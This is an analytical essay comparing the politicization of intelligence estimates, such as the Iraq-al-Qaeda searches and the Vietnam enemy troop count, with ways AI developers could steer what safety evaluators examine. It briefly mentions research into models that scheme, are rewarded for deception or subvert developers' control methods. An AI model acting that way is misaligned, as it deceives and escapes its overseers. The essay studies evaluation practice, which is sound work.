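# How pressure from deployers could skew what AI safety evaluations examine

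## What politicization means, and who evaluates AI systems

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI model, or reviewing the company that built it, to find out what harm the model could cause and whether the precautions are good enough. Companies rely on the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. But they usually want to release the model, and they control most of what an evaluator can see.

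Intelligence agencies have faced similar pressure for much longer. They assess foreign threats for officials who often already have a policy, and scholars and former officers have studied how those officials' preferences influence the assessments. This influence is usually called politicization. Officials have rarely given direct orders to change a conclusion. More often, they have got what they wanted through the questions they asked, the categories they accepted and the findings they chose to stress. AI companies might influence the people who test their systems in each of these ways.

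### How an intelligence estimate is made

An estimate is a written judgment about something uncertain, such as the strength of a foreign army or the intentions of a foreign government. Its consumers are the people who use it to make decisions. In the United States, these are the president and vice president, the White House staff, cabinet secretaries, military commanders and members of Congress.

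Work on an intelligence estimate often begins with a tasking, a consumer's request that sets the question. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes one from January 2025, when Julia Curlee was running intelligence programs at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, wanted to know whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Curlee sent the question to the National Intelligence Council, the most senior analytic body of the US intelligence agencies. Legislators can also request estimates, as members of Congress did in 2002 when they asked for one on Iraqi weapons before voting on the war. The agencies wrote that estimate in a hurry. They choose many other subjects themselves, because they can examine only a fraction of the possible subjects.

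Analysts then write a draft that combines secret reporting with public information. In *The Perils of Politicization*, Pillar draws on 28 years at the CIA to explain why the draft is easy to influence. A question that sounds like a yes or no, such as whether Iraq had banned weapons, requires separate judgments about each weapon and delivery system, which in turn rest on judgments about individual pieces of evidence. Most of these judgments are matters of degree. Pillar compares an intelligence judgment to a sliding lever that a slight push will shift, whereas the public imagines a switch with two positions.

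Managers at several levels then question the draft and can send it back for more work. If several agencies have a stake in the subject, they negotiate the text. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, notes that they often reach agreement by watering down the conclusions and leaving room for dissent in the footnotes. The most exclusive finished product is the President's Daily Brief, which briefers carry to the president and a few others. Estimates reach a wider circle, and some become public through leaks or declassification. Recipients don't have to read these products or agree with them.

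### What counts as politicization

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, defines politicization as the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences. He distinguishes it from neglect, where policymakers ignore intelligence, and from what he calls excessive harmony, where policymakers and analysts stop challenging each other. The difference between neglect and politicization sometimes depends on motive. An official who quotes only the agreeable reports is neglecting the rest if he just needs something to cite, but he is politicizing if he does it to let analysts know which reports are welcome.

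Rovner defines direct politicization as intervention to change a specific conclusion, with rewards for analysts who go along and threats for those who do not. He also includes the appointment of compliant managers in this category. Indirect politicization works through tacit signals about the answer a leader wants. Rovner quotes Paul O'Neill, a former Treasury secretary, as saying, "You don't have to issue an edict, or twist arms, or be overt." Curlee's examples of such signals are repeated taskings, the choice of questions, and who gets access.

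Pillar defines politicization more broadly, as a compromise of the objectivity of intelligence, or of how officials use it, to serve policy or political aims. So a leader who misleads the public with accurate but selected reports has politicized intelligence even if no analyst changed a word. Pillar thinks most of the distortion in analysts' own judgments happens without any signal from their superiors. Analysts learn from the news what their superiors want, they work in a hierarchy with those superiors at the top, and the evidence on hard questions seldom points firmly one way. His example is the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, when analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from ambiguous intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers a second time. A historian at the agency later called it an "analytic coin toss." The analysts concluded that there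 had been an attack, as the White House wanted, but later research suggests they were wrong.

Rovner's definition requires someone to engage in manipulation, while Pillar's can apply even when nobody did anything improper. A usable definition for AI has to cover both cases, so politicization here means shaping an assessment, or how it is used, to fit a preferred policy or decision. Indirect pressure is the form of politicization that works without an order, through signals such as repeated requests, selective access or rewards.

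Analysts can also skew findings themselves. Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, describes a late-1960s dispute over whether North Vietnam was moving arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. CIA analysts long denied it, and according to the agency's own history, some of them had not wanted to give the military an excuse to widen the war. An AI evaluator with strong views about the technology's dangers could similarly be biased against the developer. Warner adds that politicians sometimes allege politicization for their own advantage, which is a reason to be careful with any single accusation. Since 1992, US law has required intelligence analysis to be timely, objective and independent of political considerations.

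### Why leaders press for support

Rovner's theory starts from the question of why a president who dislikes an estimate would pressure the agency to rewrite it. Doing so risks a scandal, and the president could ignore the estimate instead.

His answer, which he calls the oversell model, is that leaders want to use the estimate to persuade an audience. An agency's backing persuades skeptics because the agency has secret information that outsiders cannot check and a reputation for independence. Caveats make that backing less persuasive, and open disagreement weakens it further. A leader who needs the backing therefore has a motive to get rid of both.

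In Rovner's account, politicization requires both a public commitment that would be damaging for the leader to abandon and opposition from at least one "critical constituency". This is a domestic group that can defeat the policy or end the leader's career, such as the voters, the legislature, the leader's own party or a single-issue lobby. Both conditions are necessary because leaders politicize to defend their commitments and persuade opponents. Rovner expects direct politicization when the commitment is strong and the opposition dangerous, and indirect politicization when either is milder.

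His first comparison is between two episodes from the Vietnam War. In 1964 the Office of National Estimates, which wrote the CIA's most important forecasts, challenged the domino theory, the basis of the case for intervention. President Lyndon Johnson had so far avoided a firm commitment and faced little organized opposition, and the White House ignored the estimates. By 1967 Johnson had committed the country to a war of attrition and was losing support in Congress and among the public. When the CIA argued that enemy forces were much larger than the military's figures showed, the White House forced the agency to accept the lower count.

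Politicization might instead come from closeness, if intelligence chiefs who spend their days with policymakers end up pleasing them. The two Vietnam cases cannot rule this out, because John McCone, the CIA director in 1964, had a cold relationship with Johnson, while Richard Helms, the director in 1967, regularly took part in high-level discussions. A case from 1969 is stronger evidence against it, because analysts came under pressure despite their distance from policymakers. Richard Nixon distrusted the CIA, was hostile to Helms and kept intelligence far from policy, yet his administration still pressed for a more alarming estimate of a Soviet missile, the SS-9.

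That is decent evidence for the model, though it comes from six famous cases. Pressure that ends in a public fight leaves documents and witnesses, but there is almost no record of the quiet drift that Pillar describes. A theory built on leaders' motives for applying pressure also explains less about that drift.

### Kent, Gates and the question of distance

Intelligence officers have argued since the CIA's first years about how closely analysts should work with the policymakers they serve. The case for distance is usually associated with Sherman Kent, who directed the Office of National Estimates from 1953 to 1967, and holds that analysts who help make policy lose their objectivity. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, is usually cited for the case for closeness. He warned CIA employees that their work would become irrelevant if they ignored what policymakers cared about.

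In his 1949 book, Kent judged that being too far from users was a greater danger than being too close. Rovner thinks the stock contrast between Kent and Gates is unfair to both men, and that good relations need both objectivity and relevance. Still, the two can conflict, as the complaints about Gates show. As a senior CIA manager in the 1980s, Gates edited drafts closely and returned many for revision, a practice open to two interpretations. Supporters saw a demand for rigor, while some analysts believed that only hawkish papers were getting through and began to guess in advance what would pass.

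Closeness between leaders and intelligence analysts can also do harm without any pressure. Before the war of October 1973, Israeli leaders and military intelligence both trusted a theory, known as the Concept, that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers and missiles. Neither group tested the theory against the mounting signs of war, and Israel took its first steps toward mobilization one day before the attack.

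### Who evaluates AI systems

A developer is a company that builds an advanced AI model. A deployer is whoever puts an AI system into use, which may be a business customer or a government agency. The first deployer is usually the developer itself, so most of what follows concerns developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Internal evaluators, employees who test their company's models or assess the models' risks, do much of the testing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists the decisions that depend on such tests: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards go with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, so the claim depends heavily on how those tests were designed. OpenAI's *How we measure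 alignment* (2026) sorts the company's measurements of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend, into three groups: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior.

Third-party evaluators are outside bodies that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. They include METR, a nonprofit that assesses what advanced models can do and what risks follow, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or undermine the people overseeing them. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing before release since GPT-4, and that outside results supplement the evaluations required by its internal rulebook, the Preparedness Framework. The outside work on GPT-5 included evaluations of long-running autonomous tasks, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking.

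Governments have their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models and also studies the tests themselves. For example, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found heavy overlap in what the benchmarks measure. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Several bodies can examine the same model. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named both government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a firm called Pattern Labs as evaluators of its 2025 model o3.

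The AI document that most resembles an intelligence estimate is the risk report, in which a developer describes the risks its models pose and how it manages them. Anthropic published one in February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed the section on the danger that its models might automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Much like an intelligence estimate, the risk report is drafted and then reviewed internally and externally, but the organization being assessed writes it. By contrast, METR itself wrote the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

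An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organizations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR judged the pilot much more restrictive than that in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

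Embedding evaluators with developers seems to follow Gates's preference for closeness over Kent's caution about it, but the benefit is different. A CIA analyst who keeps away from the White House loses readers but still has the CIA's files, while an AI evaluator who keeps away from the developer loses the evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding on the grounds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before outsiders would normally see it.

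### Where the comparison is weak

In the standard intelligence case, a government uses an agency's assessment of a foreign power, and the agency owns the evidence. An AI developer uses an assessment of its own product and conduct, and it also owns the models, records and computers the evaluator needs. In Rovner's model, leaders court or bully an agency partly because its secrets lend authority to a policy. In AI evaluation, the secrets belong to the developer, which is also the party that would apply the pressure. A developer that wanted a milder finding might never need to influence anyone's judgment, because it could withhold evidence or access. For example, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit lab Transluce, explains that OpenAI decides on requests for further access in the pilot and must approve the staff who do the work.

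Military intelligence in wartime is a better parallel than the CIA, because its analysts report on a campaign that their own commanders are running. According to George Allen, a Vietnam-era intelligence official cited by Rovner, military analysts writing the "Headway Reports" of the early 1960s had orders to convey progress and leave out bad news. Curlee, then a junior analyst, recalls that a general in Baghdad in March 2005 sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks and told her to print the rest for his call with the president, which she did. This is one person's recollection, but her position was close to that of an internal evaluator, whose boss is both the reader and the subject of the report.

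AI evaluators also lack civil-service protection. Internal evaluators are company employees, and third-party evaluators need the developer's consent to get access. US intelligence analysts have a statute, written standards and an official who hears complaints of bias to protect them, but these safeguards may not hold up under pressure. When the National Intelligence Council's finding on Tren de Aragua displeased the administration, the director of national intelligence removed the council's acting chair. Analysts are still better protected than AI evaluators, but by less than the written rules suggest.

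Pillar observes that an intelligence service is not permitted to contradict the political leaders it serves in public, even when it believes they are misusing its work. Third-party evaluators are better placed in this respect, because they can publish their disagreement, within whatever limits they have accepted, and can refuse the next job. METR also deals with several developers, whereas an intelligence agency has a single government.

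Rovner's oversell model should apply in part to AI developers. They make public commitments, such as announcing products and promising safety, and they face groups able to hurt them, including legislators, customers, investors and their own staff. Anthropic says it brings in outsiders because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, so evaluators examine the private material and share their conclusions. That is a respectable reason, but the arrangement also gives evaluators' conclusions the same kind of value that Rovner found in those of intelligence agencies. If his logic holds, pressure on evaluators should be greatest when a company has promised a product and its critics are strong. This is an inference from governments to companies, and it needs evidence from cases involving companies.

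### Three grades of evidence

Cases of politicization are hard to find. Rovner's first check is for a paper trail of pressure, which he admits seldom turns up. Without one, he requires three signs together: accusations corroborated by more than one source, a sudden departure from normal methods, and an unusual effort to remove doubt or inconvenient views from the product. He could apply these checks to Vietnam because the archives had opened. The internal records of AI companies are mostly private and only a few years old, so the lack of a known case is little evidence of how often politicization happens there.

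Three grades take account of this when judging whether a mechanism from intelligence history also operates in AI.

- **Documented** means that the public record contains an actual AI case, in which a developer's choice or influence shaped what evaluators examined, concluded or published in the way the mechanism describes. The case need not show bad intent, or that the finding was wrong. A statement of the facts by the developer or the evaluator is enough, but an isolated complaint is not.
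- **Plausible** means that the conditions are there, with a developer that has both the means and a motive, but no clear case has come to light.
- **Unsupported** means that the record shows neither a case nor the conditions for one, and only the analogy with intelligence suggests the mechanism.

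## How the choice of questions steers findings

Pillar thinks choosing the questions can matter as much as shaping the answers. An assessment can be accurate and still mislead if someone with a preferred answer chose its subject. The analysts may notice nothing wrong, because nobody has changed their conclusions.

### From a request to an impression

A policymaker asks an intelligence agency about a subject and, if the answer is thin, asks again. The agency moves people from other work to search old files, order new collection and write up what they find, including scraps they would never have reported unprompted. As the reports accumulate, readers take their number as a sign that the subject is serious. Pillar describes how policymakers can look at the flow of reports and think "there really must be something there," forgetting that their own interest started it.

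The choice of questions can steer findings however scrupulous the analysts are, because the material they uncover bears on some hypotheses and not others. One pointed question, such as the White House's in 2025 about Tren de Aragua, is little evidence of politicization by itself. According to Pillar, politicization occurs when policymakers repeatedly ask for research meant to support a particular rationale for policy.

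The wording of a question can also settle part of the answer. In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), a team of former senior intelligence officers under contract to the government, reviewed the prewar intelligence work on Iraq. They found that the agencies had collected details about weapons programs whose existence they took for granted. One internal brief listed at length what the agencies still needed to learn about Iraq's weapons, but nobody treated those gaps as a reason to ask whether the programs were still running. The assumption was largely the agencies' own, so agencies can pose bad questions, as can the consumers of their intelligence.

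### The search for a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda

Pillar's main example comes from the months before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The Bush administration argued for war partly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein's government was allied with al-Qaeda, and it repeatedly asked the intelligence agencies to look for links between the two. Pillar was then the national intelligence officer responsible for the region. In 2006, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he called the link "a manufactured issue" and said that none of the agencies' own assessments had described anything close to an alliance.

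The Kerr review, quoted by the National Security Archive (2005), also found that analysts were under constant pressure to find links and responded with "exhaustive and repetitive searches". A senator said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2006) that policymakers had repeatedly told analysts to review and revise their judgments, or had kept asking the same question.

The effect on the analysis was visible by June 2002 in the CIA paper *Iraq and al-Qaida: Interpreting a Murky Relationship*. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's conclusions, reproduced by OnTheIssues, the paper's scope note described it as "purposefully aggressive" in drawing connections. That description was honest, but people who later used fragments of the intelligence could omit it. Pillar recalled seeing raw intelligence about the supposed alliance listed in the magazine *Weekly Standard*. He also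 observed that, on a careful reading, Secretary of State Colin Powell never claimed in his February 2003 speech to the United Nations that Iraq and al-Qaeda were cooperating, although the speech was clearly meant to give that impression.

Some officials also put the question to a special Pentagon unit dedicated to finding every possible link, according to Pillar's account as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006). The unit reported to Douglas Feith, the under secretary for policy, and in its briefings it accused the agencies of faulty analysis for failing to see the alliance. The Pentagon's inspector general later found, in a report quoted at a U.S. Senate hearing, that Feith's office had given senior decision-makers "alternative intelligence assessments", some of whose conclusions contradicted the agencies' consensus.

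The Senate committee found no analyst who reported pressure to change a conclusion about terrorism. It attributed the aggressive tone to analysts' desperation not to miss another threat after the attacks of September 2001. That is probably part of the explanation, since frightened analysts would have searched hard without prompting. But it doesn't explain why policymakers kept asking after getting weak answers. Pillar is not neutral, because he coordinated much of the analysis that critics later attacked, and the Kerr team also came from the intelligence world. But they agree about the repeated requests, and the CIA paper's scope note supports their account of what those searches produced.

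The requests took up working hours, and Pillar believes that the fights over al-Qaeda also left intelligence officers less willing to raise doubts about Iraq's weapons, a subject on which almost everyone already agreed and doubts were badly needed.

### What the administration did not ask

Pillar says that no administration policymaker asked him for an assessment on Iraq until a year into the war. He meant assessments that combined the views of all the agencies, which it was his job to coordinate, whereas the repeated requests he describes about al-Qaeda were for searches and supporting material. Even the weapons estimate of October 2002 was written because Congress wanted it, as Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes.

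Analysts can examine questions that policymakers haven't asked, but they can't make policymakers read the answers. The intelligence agencies did examine what might follow an invasion of Iraq. Kerr and colleagues found this work particularly insightful and say it accurately forecast how the country's ethnic and tribal factions would react. It drew on regional expertise and very little secret information, and it had little or no effect on policy. Policymakers paid little attention to this analysis of Iraqi politics and society, though they were receptive to the agencies' technical analysis of weapons, which was wrong.

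The agencies answered what Kerr and colleagues call "numerous and intense" demands with a growing stream of short memos and briefs. Nobody combined these into a picture of how Iraq worked as a country, and the speed and volume of the exchanges hid this gap. The agencies collected hardly any intelligence on some subjects, including the effects of a decade of sanctions and the suspected corruption in the UN's oil-for-food program. Kerr and colleagues mostly blame budget cuts, competing priorities and the habit of forming special centers and task forces for single issues, which took experts from the regional offices and seldom returned them.

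### A worked example with testing hours

An AI developer usually hopes that its evaluators will find nothing, whereas the Bush administration wanted its analysts to find something, so the pressure distorts findings in the opposite direction. Heavy testing of one hazard reassures people, and the danger is that evaluators will miss another hazard that they barely tested.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having hazard A and, independently, a 20% chance of having hazard B. The tests never raise a false alarm, and if a hazard is present, h hours of testing will find it with probability 1 − e^(−h/25). That probability is 33% for 10 hours, 86% for 50 and 97% for 90, so each extra hour adds less than the one before.

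A clean result makes a hazard less likely without ruling it out. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is present anyway is

0.2 × e^(−h/25) ÷ (0.2 × e^(−h/25) + 0.8).

The numerator of this fraction is the chance that the hazard was there and the testers missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the 0.8 chance that the hazard was never there. For 50 hours, the fraction is 0.027 ÷ 0.827, or about 3%. The evaluators have 100 hours in all, and the table compares two ways of dividing them.

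| Hours on A and B | A present despite clean result | B present despite clean result | At least one present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| 90 and 10 | 0.7% | 14.4% | 14.9% |

Moving 40 hours of evaluation from hazard B to hazard A makes it slightly safer to rule out A but leaves B more than four times as likely as before. The chance that the model has at least one of the hazards more than doubles, even though the total evaluation time is the same. When the two hazards start out equally likely, an even split of the hours is best.

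After the 90/10 split, the evaluators could truthfully write that 100 hours of testing had found neither hazard, and that they had tested for B and found no sign of it. A reader who assumed an even split would put the chance of B at 3% when it is 14%. The evaluators could prevent this mistake by reporting the hours spent on each hazard. If they had spent no time on B, the chance of B would still be 20%, and the report might not mention it.

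Counting tests instead of hours can mislead in the same way. The eight benchmarks in the UK AI Security Institute's study overlap so much that clean results on all of them may be evidence on far fewer than eight separate questions.

### Who chooses the risk categories

Intelligence consumers mostly send their questions one at a time, but AI developers also publish standing lists of risk categories in their safety frameworks. Risks on these lists are tested regularly, while testing for other risks depends on somebody taking an interest. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI promised to "go deep" in four tracked categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also planned a separate effort to look for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks not yet on the list.

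OpenAI rated its 2024 model GPT-4o above low risk in only one category, persuasion. A commentary from the time, *GPT-4o System Card*, reviewed the company's published tests and found it unclear whether much stronger prompting could have improved the model's persuasion results. OpenAI also brought in two outside labs, METR and Apollo Research, but for an extra check on autonomous capabilities. Those labs specialize in autonomy and deception, so the assignment was unsurprising, but by choosing them OpenAI also largely determined what they would examine.

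In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories, leaving biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Its new criteria required the harm from a tracked risk to be instantaneous or irremediable, and the harm from persuasion tends to build up slowly. This is a decent argument for using different safeguards but a worse one for measuring less, because people easily overlook slow harm unless someone is measuring it.

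The outside work that OpenAI later described closely followed the new list. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives four examples of key areas for independent evaluation: biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Three of these correspond to tracked categories. Persuasion is not among the four, nor among the company's examples of outside testing on GPT-5. These are only examples, so someone may still have tested it. Without OpenAI's help, outside researchers can study persuasion in released models, but they cannot test models before release or see the company's records.

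### What the evaluator agreements cover

Embedded evaluators negotiate their scope with the developer. In September 2026 OpenAI published the areas it wanted assessors to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists four, including the company's safeguards against misuse and its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. OpenAI included harder questions too, such as whether its training methods reward deception, and invited assessors to look for risks it might have missed.

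The agreements announced in November are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for METR. METR's first assessment will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training rewards the behavior that scores well. METR will see saved versions of the model from different stages of the run, transcripts, and monitoring records. "Within the selected run", METR may set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more.

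METR controls the questions it asks about OpenAI's largest training run, but it needs a new agreement to follow a problem into another run. A clean result would be little evidence about smaller runs trained in other ways. The largest run is still a sensible place to start, because it may well produce the newest behavior and because choosing by size is fairer than choosing by a developer's preference. OpenAI describes this as a first phase and has preliminarily agreed with METR on another assessment, which will test OpenAI's monitoring.

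Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them. OpenAI lists four claims for Apollo to assess, including that training "did not incentivize subversion" and that models have not attempted it during internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the same issues as open questions, such as whether training incentivizes subversion. The two versions are logically equivalent, but someone checking a claim may stop after failing to refute it, while someone with an open question has more reason to estimate how often a behavior occurs and under what conditions. Apollo also plans to publish the questions it could not assess.

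Transluce has the shortest of these pilots, six weeks from early December. Its staff will have access to a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Unusually, Transluce will judge the scope of those tests as well as their quality, so an outsider will examine OpenAI's choice of questions. Transluce will also publish which of its requests for more access OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know about some of the questions that went unanswered. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

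METR's recent published work at Anthropic has centered on automated R&D. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a single section of the company's August report. A companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This is an important risk, and the narrow scope did not keep METR from disagreeing with Anthropic about whether the models might have reached an early warning threshold. But anyone who hears that METR "reviewed Anthropic's risk report" could easily assume that it examined the other sections as closely. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

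If outsiders set a minimum scope for evaluations, developers would have less room to omit awkward subjects. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, proposes that every embedded assessment cover three areas: how developers monitor AI agents inside the company, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's September priorities touch on all three, but the company can change them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* instead assesses whole companies and is designed to be repeated periodically, whether or not they are releasing a model. Developers therefore cannot steer it by picking a convenient launch, although METR still depends on the models and information they agree to share.

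### Changes to the government institutes

Governments have also changed what their own evaluators examine. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The US government followed in June, when it turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems, including for possible backdoors and malign foreign influence. By the end of September, the center had published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, behind American models in performance and security.

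Ministers and officials made these changes openly, and an elected government is entitled to decide what its institutes study. There is no public evidence that a developer asked for either change, but the new remits overlap heavily with what developers already track. If companies, their contractors and two governments all concentrate on biology and hacking, their combined effort may look like the 90/10 split in the example, even though each evaluator made a reasonable choice.

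### The case for letting developers choose

A developer may know better than anyone where its systems' risks lie. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI companies, argues that internal teams know their systems deeply and that outsiders can complement their work but not replace it. In another report, it says developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results.

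For gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify, the main safety question was whether an attacker could retrain it until it became dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI ran the retraining experiments itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results, arguing that few organizations beyond the major labs had the equipment and skills to repeat the work. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. This review was probably more useful than having outsiders run a weaker version of the same experiments. However, it meant that OpenAI had asked the outsiders to judge whether its method was sound, not to find out what they could make the model do.

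The testing example can show how useful a developer's knowledge is. Suppose the developer has good evidence that hazard A has a 50% chance of being present and hazard B only 2%. The 90/10 split of the 100 hours is now much better than the even split, because after clean results it leaves about a 4% chance that at least one hazard is present, compared with about 12%.

But a developer that hoped nobody would look at B could propose the same plan. Outsiders can tell the difference only if they see the developer's reasons for thinking B unlikely, preferably in writing before the tests begin. It would also help to set aside some hours for questions the evaluators choose themselves. METR's terms at OpenAI provide for this within one training run. A developer is also likely to know most about hazards it has already met, and least about the ones outsiders might be first to notice.

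### Evaluators' own preferences

Giving evaluators the choice would not remove all bias, because they have their own reasons for preferring some questions. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the current environment rewards dramatic tests of capability (what a model can do), while results about propensity (what a model is likely to do) are harder to promote. A headline about a frightening behavior attracts almost as much attention when the model shows it 1% of the time as when it does so half the time, so evaluators have little incentive to measure the rate carefully.

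Leicht thinks developers also benefit from evidence that a model is dangerous, because it suggests that the model is powerful. They can encourage such results by choosing which evaluators get access and which findings to feature when they release a model. So even without pressure, developers and evaluators might both come to favor exciting questions over duller work on how particular harms would happen.

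Leicht argues from incentives and does not count how many evaluations of each kind have been done. OpenAI's November pilots are a partial counterexample, since most of them concern how models behave in training and ordinary internal use. Still, he identifies a weakness in the idea that independent evaluators would automatically choose a balanced set of questions. A developer that prefers alarming demonstrations to careful measurement can find evaluators with the same preference.

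### Verdict on the AI case

There is a **documented** case of a developer's choice shaping what evaluators examined. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI decided, for a good reason, that outsiders would examine its methods instead of running the experiments themselves, and it said so publicly. No public case yet shows a developer's choice of scope hiding a hazard that evaluators would otherwise have found, so this more serious effect is only **plausible**.

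## Categories and thresholds that decide what counts

Analysts can start from a fair question and count honestly, yet still reach the answer their superiors wanted if somebody else defines the terms in a way that leaves out awkward cases. An estimate of an army's size depends on who counts as a soldier. Similarly, whether an AI model is judged dangerous depends on where the threshold for danger is set and which tests are used to measure it.

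### The count of enemy forces in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the American military command in Saigon (MACV) kept a running count of enemy forces, called the order of battle. When the CIA analyst Samuel Adams began working on the subject in August 1965, the count covered North Vietnamese soldiers, Viet Cong (southern communist) soldiers, guerrillas and militia, and the Viet Cong's political cadres. Adams (1984) later described the issue as "who south of the parallel do you count as enemies?"

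MACV put the irregulars, meaning guerrillas and part-time militia, at 100,000 to 120,000. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, an official history by Ford, traces that figure to a "guesstimate" from early 1962. Adams read captured documents and concluded in September 1966 that MACV should at least double the figure. By December he put all enemy forces in the South at 600,000. Many colleagues agreed that MACV's numbers were too low, even if they didn't accept his number. In May 1967, when MACV's total was 292,000, the CIA told the State Department that the real total was probably about 500,000.

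MACV had been reporting heavy enemy losses, and in mid-1967 it predicted a "crossover", after which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them. A sudden rise in the count of enemy troops would have undermined that public claim, even if it came only from better bookkeeping. On 20 August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, warned in a cable that including two kinds of self-defense militia would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, while the command had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success," Abrams wrote, and reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the higher number. He recommended leaving the militia out of the coming national estimate.

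Richard Helms, the CIA director, wanted an estimate that every agency could sign. In September he sent George Carver, his special assistant for Vietnam, to Saigon with a team that included Adams. MACV's officers would not accept a total above 298,000. Robert Komer, who ran civil programs under the commander, General William Westmoreland, told Carver that any number for the irregulars would push the total over 400,000, which was politically unacceptable.

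After three days of argument, Carver gave in. The agreement of 14 September put enemy military strength at 249,000, listed 85,000 political cadres separately, and gave no number for the militia. The new total was about 50,000 below the one MACV had been giving the press, but the categories had changed too. With the cadres included, it would have been 334,000, above MACV's ceiling even without the militia.

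At the end of January 1968 the communists launched the Tet Offensive, whose scale shocked the American public and its leaders. Ford blames the shock partly on the deliberate understatement of enemy strength and partly on a misreading of enemy intentions. The CIA's Saigon station had warned of a general offensive, but CIA headquarters disagreed, and senior policymakers ignored the warning. A better count would have made the enemy's capacity less surprising, but it would not have shown when the attack was coming.

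### An order or an arguable dispute

Some evidence suggests that MACV ordered its officers to keep the number down. Carver cabled Helms that Westmoreland appeared to have given instructions "tantamount to direct order" to stay below 300,000. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, told intelligence official George Allen in July that he privately agreed with the 500,000 estimate, but "our hands are tied; this is a command position." Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the lower figure against Carver's team, admitted years later that he had not believed it.

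But people could also reasonably disagree about who was a combatant. MACV argued that the militia were part-time, hard to classify, poorly documented and of little military importance. In a memorandum, the CIA accepted MACV's categories as a reasonable definition of the combat threat, although it thought that coping with the war required a count of the whole insurgency. The agency also pointed out that estimates, which have to fill gaps in hard data, are usually higher than an order of battle. Allen thought the militia mattered because the North Vietnamese commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, had written that irregulars had an important strategic role. Even Carver's team disagreed about how much the exact numbers mattered.

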